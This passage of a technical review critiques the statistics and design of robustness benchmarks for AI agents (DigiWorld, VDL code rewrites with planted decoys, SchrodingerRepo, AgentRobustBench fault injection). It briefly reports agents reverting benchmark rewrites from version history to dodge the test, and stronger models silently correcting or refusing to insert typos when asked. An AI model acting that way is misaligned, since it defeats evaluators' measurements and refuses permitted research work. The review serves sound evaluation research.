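Random sampling also produces few matched pairs. Among 20 randomly drawn variants of a template, the chance that any two differ only in theme is about one in seven. For one chart, D'Oro and colleagues instead averaged each theme's results over all the other axes, so some of the gap between two themes could come from the profiles or screens that happened to be drawn with them.

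As with AndroidWorld, assuming that all tasks are equally hard overstates the noise. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on each of only a fifth of the tasks, and always passed or always failed the rest, the average expected from chance with three rollouts would fall to 0.06. Chance could therefore explain anywhere from a small part to nearly all of the reported 0.09 to 0.21.

By D'Oro and colleagues' own calculations, chance accounts for a large share of the variation between variants of the same template. They estimate that without the randomness of rollouts, the variants' success rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.05, and two variants would differ by about 0.06 on average. But the estimate is doubtful, because they put the standard deviation expected from chance at 0.28, and this part can't be larger than the total they observed, which was 0.19. The 0.28 matches a calculation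 in which every variant has the average success rate of 41%, which would again overstate the noise.

A control would settle the question. The experimenter would split repeated rollouts of the same variant into two groups, calculate the mean absolute difference between them, and attribute to the axis only the difference beyond that baseline. Averaging signed differences would also help, because chance gaps in opposite directions would cancel out while an average effect, such as a four-point drop in success from dark mode, would remain. However, an effect that helps on some tasks and hurts equally on others would also cancel out.

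Ullrich and colleagues did make this kind of comparison in OpenApps, measuring how much success varied within one version of the apps and across all eight versions. The variation across versions was consistently larger, and for several agents it was more than twice as large. Some individual effects are also far too large to be due to chance. UI-TARS, a small model that works from screenshots alone, removed a saved place from the map app in 93% of attempts with the default appearance and in none with the dark theme.

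Stronger agents seem less sensitive to appearance. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared three runs in an unchanged OSWorld environment with a mixed set of one of those runs and two with cosmetic changes. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed all three times fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, a statistically significant drop. GPT-5's share fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be chance, and Kimi K2.5's hardly changed. Claude's average success was 2.7 points lower in the mixed set. Since both sets share one run, the two changed runs must have scored about four points lower on average than the unchanged runs they replaced.

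Variation due to chance must be measured separately for each kind of task. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, studied a much shorter task, in which a model only has to write the right function calls. With randomness in word choice set to zero, the verdict varied across reruns on only 0.7% to 2.7% of the items. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning produced a typical spread 11 to 58 times larger than rerunning it. On OSWorld, by contrast, repeated rollouts of the same task often disagree.

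### Confidence intervals for nested results

Chance also affects the overall score. DigiWorld's results are nested (apps contain templates, templates have variants, and variants have rollouts), so they are not independent of one another.

D'Oro and colleagues account for this with a hierarchical bootstrap. An ordinary bootstrap resamples the collected results with replacement many times and recalculates the score each time. The middle 95% of the recalculated scores form the confidence interval. The hierarchical version resamples the templates within each app, then the values along each axis, then the rollouts. The team averages within each app first, so the shopping app with 58 templates counts no more than the music app with 14.

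DigiWorld tested the bootstrap method on simulated benchmarks with known true scores. Each had 15 apps, eight templates per app, 27 variants per template and three rollouts per variant. A 95% interval should contain the true score in 95% of such experiments. The intervals contained it in 17% of experiments when the bootstrap resampled only the rollouts, 56% when it also resampled the values along each axis, and 95% when it resampled the templates too.

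As in AndroidWorld, the templates matter so much because extra rollouts can't make up for having few of them. In the DigiWorld simulation, success rates on the templates within an app have a standard deviation of about 0.25. With eight templates, the app's score therefore has a standard error of 0.25 / √8, or about 9 percentage points, even with unlimited rollouts.

The intervals can also be wider than necessary. In a simulation with smaller differences between templates, they contained the true score every time. The method never redraws the apps, because D'Oro and colleagues treat them as a fixed selection. The interval therefore describes performance on these 15 apps, and the uncertainty about phone apps in general is larger.

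On the real benchmark, the intervals for Claude and Gemini overlapped broadly, while GPT-5.4 scored clearly lower.

### What it costs

D'Oro and colleagues plan for 387 × 20 = 7,740 rollouts per model, which they say takes a few hours if many run in parallel. At the 3.9 minutes per task that M3A needed on AndroidWorld, these rollouts would take about 500 hours of emulator time. They randomly sample at most 0.24% of the variants. This small fraction is not a major weakness, because the precision of an average depends mostly on the sample size and very little on how many variants remain unused.

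The best way to divide the 20 rollouts depends on what is being measured. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) proves that, for a fixed number of runs, running each sampled variant once gives the most precise estimate of average success on a task's variants. Repeating a variant averages out only the agent's randomness, while running a new one also averages out differences between variants. One rollout per variant is the worst choice for measuring mean absolute differences, because every gap is then either 0 or 1. An experimenter who wants both measurements needs a separate set of matched variants with repeated rollouts.

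Building the apps was probably the larger part of the work. D'Oro and colleagues don't report how long the 15 took, but each needed its own database, theming system, data profiles and rules for resolving placeholders. MobileGym's 60 person-days give a rough idea of the scale.

AI agents can now do much of this kind of work. In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck had agents turn existing software into test environments, producing over 10,000 tasks for more than 200 applications. But other people had designed that software, so adding DigiWorld's axes would still require finding out how each application stores its data and appearance. *Screen2Bench* (2026) builds an interactive copy of an app from screen recordings, without access to the original or its source code. Its builders have to implement every type of screen in the recordings, produce at least one validated task for each recorded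 workflow, and show that a reset restores the same starting state. Such a copy would be easier to modify than the original app, but the recordings don't show how the app behaves on screens that nobody visited.

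## VDL: rewriting code repositories without changing their behaviour

On a phone benchmark, a variant with a new amount or contact usually needs a new expected result. Software repair benchmarks can avoid this by using a program to rewrite the code that the agent has to repair, so that it looks different but behaves the same. This kind of rewrite is called a semantics-preserving transformation, and it lets the benchmark reuse the original tests for every variant.

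*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, August 2026) presents VDL (Variant Distribution Language), a small programming language for rewriting code repositories without changing their behaviour. A VDL program, or generator, takes a repository (a software project's folder of files) and randomly chooses which transformations to apply, in which files and at how many places. Each run gives a different variant. The program also fixes the probability of every choice, so an experimenter can state exactly which population of variants a score applies to.

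### Why the original tests still apply

Mahmud and colleagues took their tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two collections of real issues from public software projects. The agent gets a description of the issue and the repository as it was before the fix. The success checker runs tests that fail at the start and must pass once the issue is resolved. It also runs tests that already pass and must keep passing, to check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. Each task includes a reference solution, which is a code change that resolves the issue.

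Two repositories are equivalent if, on every possible input, they return the same values or raise the same errors, have the same external effects, and either both finish or both run forever. VDL's catalog is meant to contain only transformations that always produce an equivalent repository. Only one VDL command changes the repository, and it can only apply transformations from the catalog to source files, not to tests. Equivalence is transitive, so any sequence of correct transformations leaves the task unchanged. This holds for any generator written in VDL.

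Mahmud and colleagues run only the first of the two quick tests for invalid variants, checking that the checker reports failure on the starting state. They can't simply run the reference solution, the second test, because it is a list of edits to particular lines, and the generator may have changed those lines. Every variant is still solvable, because an agent could in principle overwrite the rewritten files with the original ones, including the fix, and every test would pass.

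The weak point is the assumption that the transformations preserve behaviour, which has been tested but not proven. Equivalence also covers only runtime behaviour, so a line of code quoted in an issue description may no longer exist in the variant. This makes the task harder but not invalid.

### From repository to variant

The experiment used a single generator, which builds each variant in three steps:

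1. It draws 3 of the 14 transformations in the catalog.
2. For each one, it draws a probability *p* between 0 and 1. It selects every file that the reference solution changes, and each other source file with probability *p*.
3. In each selected file, it finds all the places where the transformation could apply and rewrites a random 70% of them, rounding up.

Because *p* varies, some variants differ from the original in a few files and others in nearly all. In the median variant, the transformations targeted 6.9% of source lines for SWE-bench Verified tasks and 7.7% for SWE-bench Pro tasks, not counting inserted lines.

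Some transformations imitate what a developer might do, such as swapping the two branches of an `if` statement or renaming a local variable. Others are deliberately odd, such as wrapping a block of code in a condition that is always true. The following one replaces a simple loop. Before:

```python
for payment in log:
    print(payment)
```

After:

```python
items_k3 = iter(log)
while True:
    try:
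        payment = next(items_k3)
    except StopIteration:
        break
    print(payment)
```

Both versions print each payment in the log once and then stop. The second spells out steps that Python normally handles itself: `iter` prepares to go through the log, `next` fetches one entry, and `StopIteration` signals that none are left. (The example leaves out a flag that VDL uses to keep track of early exits.)

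Two of the 14 transformations plant decoys. Suppose the issue description says that the app wrongly reports "insufficient funds". A function that has nothing to do with the error might look like this:

```python
def rename(contact, name):
    contact.name = name
```

The generator can turn it into this:

```python
def rename(contact, name):
    note = "insufficient funds"
    contact.name = name
```

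Nothing reads `note`, so the function works as before, but an agent that searches the repository for "insufficient funds" will now find this line too. The other decoy transformation adds a method that does nothing and whose name comes from the issue description. To choose the decoys, the model under test lists the method names and quoted strings in the description, and the generator then chooses up to five of them. It makes one pass over the files for each decoy, with a limit of 10 files per pass. About 40% of the possible sets of three transformations include at least one that plants decoys.

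Since each model supplies its own list, different models face slightly different variants.

### Rewrites that are safe almost everywhere

One of the 14 transformations swaps the two sides of an expression such as `a + b`. This is harmless for numbers, but Python also uses `+` to join text, and `"pay" + "ment"` is not the same as `"ment" + "pay"`. Lists have the same problem, and programmers can define their own meaning of `+` for new kinds of object. Python code often doesn't state whether `a` is a number or text, and the answer may be in another file. VDL therefore uses a tool that tries to infer the types of both sides, and swaps them only if both types are known to be safe.

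The published rule still seems to allow some swaps that change behaviour, because it depends only on types. If `a` and `b` are calls to functions that return numbers, swapping them also changes which function runs first. This can change the result if one call modifies something that the other reads.

The two examples above also have exceptions. The loop rewrite would fail in a file that defines its own `next` function, so VDL checks for that. The decoy line can affect behaviour even though nothing reads `note` by name, because a Python function can list all its local variables. VDL skips functions that do so.

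These cases are rare, but a single variant can contain thousands of rewrites. Suppose a rule is wrong at one place in 10,000 and the generator applies it at 3,000 places. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%. About five in 20 such variants would be broken.

Published transformations are often much less reliable than that. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, took 39 transformations from four earlier publications and manually checked up to 20 functions rewritten by each. They found that 23 changed what the code did. The other 16 may also be unsafe, since a transformation that fails on 5% of functions would pass a check of 20 more than a third of the time.

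Context makes a repository harder to rewrite than a short program. In *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?*, Guan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) rewrote small, self-contained programs and asked models to predict their output or translate them into another language. Their example loop rewrite increases a counter by one at the end of each pass. This is correct for the loop they show, but in a loop with a `continue` statement, which jumps straight to the next pass, it would skip the increase and could run forever. VDL's loop fetches the next item at the start of each pass, so `continue` doesn't cause this problem.

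To look for errors in their catalog, Mahmud and colleagues used differential testing, running two versions of a program on the same tests and comparing the results. They applied each transformation on its own, at every possible place, in three projects: SymPy (symbolic mathematics), sqlfluff (a checker for database queries) and xarray (tables of scientific data). All 42,971 tests in these projects gave the same result under all 14 transformations. Before running an agent on a variant, they ran that task's tests and discarded the variant if any result differed from the original.

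This is good evidence against common errors, but tests can't reveal a change in code that they never run. The first check also covers only three projects and one transformation at a time, while a variant combines three transformations, often in another project. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, tested much more heavily. They ran the original programs on automatically generated inputs for 48 hours and compared the outputs with those of the rewritten versions, but they still say this doesn't guarantee equivalence. An undetected error could mislead an agent and add to the measured drop, much as unsolvable variants do.

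### Small drops, unevenly spread

The experiment covered 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, all of which Claude Opus 4.5 had solved before. Mahmud and colleagues paired each of four models (Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B) with each of two scaffolds. Mini-SWE agent gives the model only a command line, while OpenCode adds helper agents and tools for searching and editing. Each of the eight pairs attempted every original task 20 times and 20 variants of it once each, for a total of 17,280 runs.

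The table shows averages over the four models.

| Scaffold | Benchmark | Success on original code | Drop on variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE agent | SWE-bench Verified | 89.1% | 1.3 points |
| OpenCode | SWE-bench Verified | 81.2% | 1.7 points |
| mini-SWE agent | SWE-bench Pro | 76.4% | 1.9 points |
| OpenCode | SWE-bench Pro | 79.3% | 3.7 points |

Success fell by an average of 2.1 points across the 16 configurations, counting each benchmark separately. It fell in 13 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in six. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Opus with mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro.

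The six significant results rely on approximate confidence intervals, which may be somewhat too narrow. A stricter bound that holds at any sample size has a margin of 7 to 8 points, so even the largest drop would not be significant under it. But chance is unlikely to explain why most configurations got worse. If the rewrites had no effect, each configuration would be about as likely to improve as to get worse, and 13 or more of the 16 would get worse only about 1% of the time. The intervals also describe only these 54 tasks, so they don't show how large the drop would be on others.

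The evidence about individual tasks is much weaker. With 20 runs per version, a task's success rate has to change by roughly 25 percentage points before chance is unlikely to explain it. This happened in 14 of the 432 combinations of task and configuration, and at least two were improvements. Chance alone could produce that many, since a 5% false-positive rate would give about 22. Three tasks account for about two-thirds of the 6.7-point drop, but these are the three largest of 26 noisy differences, so their true effects are probably smaller.

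Mahmud and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the model, scaffold and benchmark together, because the ranking of the models changed from one setup to another. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost the least of the four models with mini-SWE agent (0.2 points) and the most with OpenCode (5.2 points). The standard error of the difference between the two drops could be as large as 3 points, so some of the changes in ranking may be noise. Either way, a small drop in one setup is not a reason to expect a small drop in another.

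The effect on cost was more consistent. In successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, the average cost per task rose in all eight configurations, by up to 23.0%. The number of steps rose by at most 9.9%, so a large part of the extra cost came from the agent reading or writing more at each step.

The run logs suggest several ways the rewrites cause problems for agents. Opus searched one repository for a term from the issue and was misled by planted strings. In another project, a test failed on a line whose text VDL had split in two. Kimi attributed the failure to the split, concluded that its own change was fine, and submitted an incorrect fix.

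### Why 20 variants and one run each

As mentioned in the discussion of DigiWorld, for a fixed number of runs, the estimate of average success is most precise when each run uses a new variant. The proof is short.

Let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of the success rate across all variants. Because the agent itself behaves randomly, the result of one run on a variant with success rate *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Let ν be the average of this variance over all variants.

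If an experimenter runs each variant *K* times, the measured rate for one randomly drawn variant has variance σ² + ν/*K*, since repetition shrinks only the agent's part of the noise. Averaging over *N* independent variants divides both parts by *N*:

variance = σ²/*N* + ν/(*NK*)

With a fixed budget of *R* = *NK* runs, *N* equals *R*/*K*, and the formula becomes:

variance = (*K*σ² + ν)/*R*

The first part grows with *K* and the second depends only on the total number of runs, so *K* = 1 is best. If all variants are equally hard, σ² is zero and the choice of *K* makes no difference.

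Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on half the variants and 40% of the time on the other half. Then μ is 60%, σ² is 0.04 and ν is 0.20. With a budget of 20 runs, the standard error is 11 points for 20 variants run once each, 14 points for four variants run five times each, and 22 points for one variant run 20 times.

The design works because a new variant takes little more work than a repeated run. A program generates the variant, and the task's own tests check it. If a person had to review every variant, it could take less work to make fewer variants and run each one more often.

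With only one run per variant, the experiment can measure the average drop on a task, but it can't show whether a few especially confusing variants cause it. The variance of a single result is always σ² + ν = μ(1 − μ), however the total divides between σ² and ν. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time on every variant would therefore produce the same kind of data as one that always solves 60% of the variants and never solves the rest.

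### Agents that undo the changes

VDL lets the experimenter control the size of the edit precisely by setting the number of transformations, the share of files and the share of places to rewrite. Mahmud and colleagues define versions of the generator that rewrite 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the matching places, and they expect success to stay steady up to some threshold and then decline. They have run only the 70% version. The other four would need 4,320 runs on variants for each pair of model and scaffold.

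A larger edit may not have a larger effect, because agents can notice it. Without the limits on decoys, agents often recognized that someone had tampered with the code and restored the original from the project's version history, which turned the variant back into the base task. For example, if an agent succeeds on 80% of original tasks and 70% of rewritten ones, and restores the original code half the time, its measured success rate is 75%, a drop of 5 points. If a heavier edit lowers success on rewritten tasks to 60% but the agent restores the original 90% of the time, the measured rate is 78%, so the heavier edit appears to do less harm.

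The limits reduced this problem but didn't remove it. In one run, MiniMax found all the rewrites in the latest history entry and reversed them before submitting its fix. Deleting the history, or merging the rewrites into an older entry, would presumably prevent this shortcut. It would also remove a possible hint about which files to change. The generator always selects the files that the reference solution changes, so when *p* is small, the list of recently changed files may be short and include the right ones.

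More natural rewrites may also be harder to undo. Zhu and colleagues collected common kinds of change from real project histories, such as moving repeated code into a shared function, and had a language model apply them to other projects. Agents told about the changes recovered much of their lost performance on simple artificial rewrites, but very little on the natural ones.

The kind of edit can matter more than its size. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewrote SWE-bench Verified repositories to spread information across files. It routed each import (a line that loads code from another file) through a chain of four intermediate files, renamed the file that needed fixing, surrounded it with similar-looking fakes, and moved constants into separate data files. The same tests still applied, but average success across eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%. *RepoMirage* appeared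 three months before the VDL study, which described itself as the first of its kind.

That 17-point drop is much larger than VDL's 1.3-point drop on the same benchmark and scaffold. The models and the selection of tasks differ, but the more likely reason for the gap is that most VDL rewrites leave the relevant code where an agent expects to find it. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5 had opened only one file in 54% of the original tasks it solved. Their rewrites make it much harder to solve a task that way.

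### SchrodingerRepo and the case for fresh variants

Rewriting code can also help when a model may have seen the benchmark's tasks during training. SWE-bench tasks come from well-known public projects, so the training data may include the repository, the issue and even the fix. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested for this by giving models a task's identifier and parts of its description, without the code. Human experts judged that, on more than 65% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, each model recalled details it had not been given. On more than 18%, it recalled specific lines of the fix or details of the tests.

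A fixed set of rewritten repositories would stop helping once it also ended up in training data. A generator can produce new variants for every evaluation, so a model can't have memorized their exact text. Recording a random seed would make each variant reproducible, but Mahmud and colleagues didn't fix one. They suggest that others reproduce the study by drawing new variants and checking whether the average effect is similar.

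A model can still apply what it learned from the original code to a fresh variant, because the bug and the idea behind the fix stay the same. When Guan and colleagues deliberately trained a model on their original benchmark, the training also moderately affected its scores on the rewritten programs.

SchrodingerRepo, the system that Chen and colleagues built, creates its variants when the evaluation starts. It changes four things:

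- A language model rewords the issue description, and a second one checks that no requirement has been lost.
- A translation layer renames the project's files, functions and classes. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, may appear as `LedgerSuite`. The names on disk don't change, because the layer translates everything the agent reads and then translates its commands back.
- A program shuffles the order of functions and classes within a file, while keeping any that depend on one another in a valid order.
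- A language model rewrites the code near the fix in a different form.

VDL leaves the issue description alone and renames only local variables, so the names of files, functions and classes stay familiar. It rewrites code by fixed rules, whereas SchrodingerRepo uses a language model, which can make more varied changes. No general argument shows that the model's changes are safe, so only the task's tests can check them. The tests can't check SchrodingerRepo's reworded issue descriptions, so a person makes the final check.

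The experiments differ too. Chen and colleagues used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified for three models and the 300 tasks with the clearest signs of memorization for a fourth, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Every model ran in mini-SWE agent, on three variants per task. With all four changes together, success fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, with the largest drop for Gemini. They also tested each change separately on the other three models:

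| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded description | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| New names | 7.4 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| New order within files | 1.6 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Rewritten code near the fix | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| All four | 8.4 | 11.2 | 6.0 |

The values are drops in percentage points. The two changes most similar to VDL's, reordering and rewriting code, caused average drops of about 2 points, close to the 1.3 points that VDL measured with the same scaffold and benchmark. Most of the difference between the two systems' main results therefore seems to come from renaming, which VDL doesn't do.

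New names made agents search much longer. In one Django task, an agent found and fixed the faulty code in 37 actions under the original names, but took 217 actions to submit the same fix under the new ones. More than 80% of the extra actions that GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek took on the variants went into exploring the repository rather than editing or testing.

The agents may have struggled because they had memorized the old names, or because the new names are worse. A reader can tell from `QuerySet` that the code deals with database queries, while `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting, which would confuse even a programmer who had never seen Django. To separate the two explanations, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks dated after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the changes, and they conclude that the changes don't in themselves make tasks harder.

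This control is too small to support that conclusion firmly. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model lost about a quarter of its successes. The same proportional loss on the newer tasks would be 4 points, or four to five tasks, and the standard error of a comparison between two runs of 110 tasks can reach 5 points. The newer tasks were also much harder for the model, so it had few successes to lose. A larger set of recent tasks that the model can usually solve would be a better test.

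## AgentRobustBench: rules, language-model edits and runtime faults compared

VDL changes its tasks with fixed rules only, while AgentRobustBench (also called RobustBench-TC) applies three methods to one set of tasks. In *When Simulation Lies*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made 3,522 variants of 199 base tasks from five existing benchmarks. Some variants come from fixed rules, some from a language model, and some from a program that returns an error message while the model being tested is working. The language-model calls cost less than $10 in total.

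The base tasks are much shorter than a phone task or a software repair. The model reads a request and a short list of tools, and usually has to write one correct tool call. A program checks success by comparing this call with a stored reference call. For "What is the capital of Brazil?", the reference is a call to `country_info.capital` with Brazil as the country.

### Twenty-two types of change

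Zhou and colleagues sort their 22 types of change into four groups, according to which part of the agent's situation they affect.

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads ("Observation") | Typos in the request; paraphrases of the request, the tool descriptions or the descriptions of tool inputs | "Find the type" becomes "Identify the kind" |
| Tools on offer ("Action") | Five kinds of duplicate with the same name as the correct tool; extra tools with related functions | A second `AddAgenda` tool that takes the wrong inputs |
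| Tool names and notes ("Reward") | Misleading notes about cost or speed, each with three ways of naming the tools | A tool with `_Budget` in its name and a higher cost in its description |
| Result of the first call ("Transition") | Timeout, rate limit, rejected credentials, server error, malformed response, schema error | "HTTP 500 Internal Server Error" |

To show that such problems occur in practice, Zhou and colleagues linked each type to a bug report on GitHub or to a published study. When they reread the reports, they found that two did not match, including one that described an error in a scoring program. They replaced both, and acknowledge that four of the 22 types still have no report that matches exactly.

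Even a matching report can describe a different failure from the one the benchmark tests. In the report behind the duplicate tools, two servers registered the same tool name, which froze OpenAI's software for building agents. In the benchmark nothing freezes, and the model has to work out which inputs to use. The report behind the timeout concerns LangChain, a library for building agents, whose default settings had no time limit, so agents could wait forever without receiving a timeout message. In the benchmark, the model receives a clear message that the tool has timed out.

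### One example of each method

In one base task, the user asks an assistant to add "Lunch with friends" to a calendar. The correct tool, `AddAgenda`, requires an access token, the content, the time and the location. A rule adds a second tool, also named `AddAgenda`, with no description and the wrong inputs. The reference call stays the same, and because the tools share a name, whether the model passes depends on the inputs it supplies. The rule doesn't use randomness or call a model, so anyone who runs it gets the same variant.

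A language model (GPT-5-mini) paraphrases the request, with instructions not to change names, numbers, dates or technical terms. For example, it reworded a request to find the type of a gene mutation as a request to identify its kind. The reference call again stays the same, but here its correctness depends on whether the model followed the instructions.

A runtime fault leaves the request and the tools unchanged. In one task, a user asks for a bank balance and supplies a token, and the model correctly calls `QueryBalance`. The harness, the program that runs the test, intercepts the call and replies that the tool timed out. The model then gets one recovery turn, which is the only turn the checker grades. A correct call earns full credit, even if it repeats the previous one. One small model failed because it asked the user for the token again.

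### When retrying is the wrong answer

On a base task, the checker tests whether the model can write the right call. After a fault, it tests whether the model immediately writes that call again. This is reasonable when a balance query times out. But if "Send $50 to Alice" times out, the payment may have gone through, and the checker would fail a careful agent for looking at the payment log before trying again.

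An immediate retry is hard to justify for two of the six faults. One is a message that the user's credentials are invalid or expired, so sending them again is pointless and asking for new ones is sensible. The other is a message that the agent has exceeded a limit on calls per minute, so it should wait. These two faults also caused the largest drops in accuracy.

| Fault | Average drop, 21 models | Drop for o4-mini |
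|---|---|---|
| Malformed response | 14 points | 4.0 points |
| Timeout | 15 | 8.5 |
| Server error | 23 | 9.5 |
| Schema error | 30 | 18.6 |
| Rate limit | 43 | 63.8 |
| Rejected credentials | 49 | 61.3 |

Zhou and colleagues' figures show large differences between error types, although they write that the type of error matters little compared with the choice of model. Some of the measured drop is probably due to false fails. Without the last two faults, the group's average drop would be 21 points instead of 29.

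Zhou and colleagues trained a small model on variants from the other three groups, and its score drop on runtime faults shrank from 31.5 to 23.1 points, although the training included no such faults. They attribute this to the model retrying more persistently. Its score also improved on rejected credentials, where persistence may not be desirable.

### Why an older model wrote the typos

Zhou and colleagues added typos with GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model than GPT-5-mini, because they found that stronger models tended to correct the typos silently or refuse to insert them.

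A language model may make stronger or weaker changes than its prompt requests. The typo prompt asked for two to four typos and told the model to leave names and technical terms alone, but one published variant contains at least five typos, another misspells "Polymorphism", and a third changes a patient's name to "Jonh". If researchers switch to a newer model and keep the prompt, they may get weaker changes, and scores on the old and new variants will not be comparable.

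A generator that silently corrects typos turns variants back into base tasks and hides part of any drop in performance, as do agents that undo VDL's rewrites. A program can detect this by comparing each variant's text with the base task's. It could also insert an exact number of typos itself and record the random seed, so this type of change hardly needs a language model.

According to *RoTBench* (2024), one of the five source benchmarks, the GPT models it tested coped worse with mild noise because of their ability to correct noise.

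### Checking that the meaning survived

For each of the four types in the text group, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare up to 50 variants with their originals. It rated each pair from 1 (the intent is broken) to 5 (the intent and information are identical). Paraphrased requests averaged 5.00, tool descriptions 4.98, typos 4.94 and descriptions of tool inputs 4.72. No pair scored 2 or lower.

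These are good results, but even a score of 3 can be a problem, because it means that an input or constraint has become ambiguous. A variant with the misspelled name "Jonh" received a 3, and a model that copies the misspelling into its tool call gets the name wrong. A variant that changed "standard deviation" to "variance measure" also received a 3, but those are different quantities, and a model that supplies the variance would fail.

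The check also has limits. An unchanged text would get a perfect 5, so the ratings can't reveal silently corrected typos. Although a sample of 50 contained no broken pairs, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. The team didn't apply this check to the extra tools that GPT-5-mini wrote. These are supposed to be similar to the correct tool but unable to do the job. If one of them can do it, the checker will wrongly reject a model that uses it.

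### Large differences between the groups

Twenty of the 21 models are small, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), and two of those are the team's own. The last is OpenAI's o4-mini, from April 2025. All are far behind the best models of late 2026, so the sizes of the drops may no longer apply to current agents. Larger models did better on the base tasks, but their drops were not consistently smaller.

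| What changes | Method | Types | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads | Language model | 4 | 3 points |
| Tools on offer | Rules | 5 | 17 |
| Tools on offer | Language model | 1 | 9 |
| Tool names and notes | Mostly rules | 6 | 41 |
| Result of the first call | Runtime fault | 6 | 29 |

No model lost as much as 5 points on average from changes to the text. Typos caused most of that loss. They lowered scores by 8 points on average, while each kind of paraphrase lowered them by 2 or less.

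Misleading names and notes had the largest effect, but two of the six types account for much of it. These two add a tool with an abbreviated name and make it the new correct answer. In the Brazil task, the new tool is `cou_info.cap`. A model that calls the original `country_info.capital` fails, even though that tool is still on the list and the request doesn't mention cost or speed.

Zhou and colleagues call this name bias, because only the description identifies the abbreviated tool as the right one. But choosing the original tool is an error only if the descriptions give a good reason to avoid it. The average drop was 55 points on these two types and 31 on the other four. For o4-mini, the drops were 60 and 13 points.

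The comparison with the base tasks is also uneven. Zhou and colleagues calculate every drop from a model's accuracy on all 199 base tasks. The benchmark ToolEyes supplies 51 of these, but they state that it doesn't contribute to the groups that change the available tools or the tools' names and notes.

Suppose a model completes 46 of the 51 ToolEyes tasks and 82 of the other 148. Its overall accuracy is 64%, but its accuracy on the 148 tasks that have these variants is 55%. A change with no effect would therefore appear to lower accuracy by 9 points. ToolEyes tasks may well be easier, because their checker looks mainly at the name of the tool. Comparing each variant with its own base task would remove the problem.

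### Why the results don't rank the methods

The table doesn't show whether rules make harder variants than language models do, because each method mostly changed a different part of the benchmark. The language model mostly reworded text, the rules mostly added or renamed tools, and only the harness changed the result of a call. A rule that replaced words with synonyms might have had as little effect as the paraphrases, and a language model might have written even more misleading tool notes.

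The labels are not entirely clear either, because Zhou and colleagues list all six types of misleading names and notes as rule-generated but write elsewhere that GPT-5-mini rewrote some of the descriptions.

The available tools are the only thing both methods changed, and even there the comparison is poor. The rules added duplicates with the same name, while the language model added tools with different names and related functions. The published accuracies also imply that the duplicates covered only 125 to 133 tasks, while the model-written tools covered all 199. A fair test would have both methods make the same kind of change to the same tasks, such as rewording each request by a similar amount, and would check both sets of variants for validity.

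### Setting the intensity of faults

AgentRobustBench's harness always injects exactly one fault, at the first tool call, so every model that makes a call faces it at the same point. It has no setting for the strength of the fault. ReliabilityBench, which Gupta published in January 2026, combines reworded requests with faults and has an intensity setting, λ, that controls how likely each tool call is to fail. λ values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 correspond to failure rates of 7.5%, 17.5% and 27.5%.

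The levels also differ in the kinds of fault they include. The lightest has timeouts, delays and empty responses. The middle one keeps the timeouts but replaces the rest with rate limits, incomplete data, changed data formats and outdated data. The heaviest adds failures that spread from one tool to another. If the success rate dropped from one level to the next, the cause could be more frequent faults or worse ones. Gupta ran only λ = 0 and λ = 0.2, so the experiments don't test the rest of the scale.

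A failure rate per call also gives longer tasks more faults. Agents averaged 2.1 calls in Gupta's scheduling tasks and 5.4 in the travel tasks. At a 17.5% failure rate, the chance of at least one fault is about 1 − 0.825^2.1 = 33% for scheduling and 1 − 0.825^5.4 = 65% for travel. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) notes the same effect in its own fault tests. An experimenter who wants equal exposure across tasks has to inject the same number of faults into each rollout instead.

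Gupta's ReliabilityBench handles scoring better because it checks the final state, for example whether the right passenger has a confirmed flight, so the agent can retry, look something up or take another route. The same checker works with and without faults. With both faults and moderately reworded requests, success fell from 96.9% to 84.0%.

Gupta also tested some faults separately and concluded that rate limits do the most damage, but the evidence is weak. Agents succeeded in 75 of 80 rollouts with rate limits, 77 of 80 with a mixture of faults and 79 of 80 with timeouts alone, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. The two models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are also old.

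Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected a single fault into complete rollouts, at or after a chosen step, and let later calls work normally. Six models attempted 24 tasks, and a checker compared each final state with the one the same model had reached without a fault. Two fault-free runs agreed only 63.3% of the time. Against that baseline, timeouts had no clear effect, while removing a tool reduced agreement to 39.9%. The tasks and models differ from those in AgentRobustBench, and Kraishan's prompt told agents to keep going if a tool malfunctioned. Still, the result suggests that grading a single recovery turn makes timeouts look more harmful than they are.

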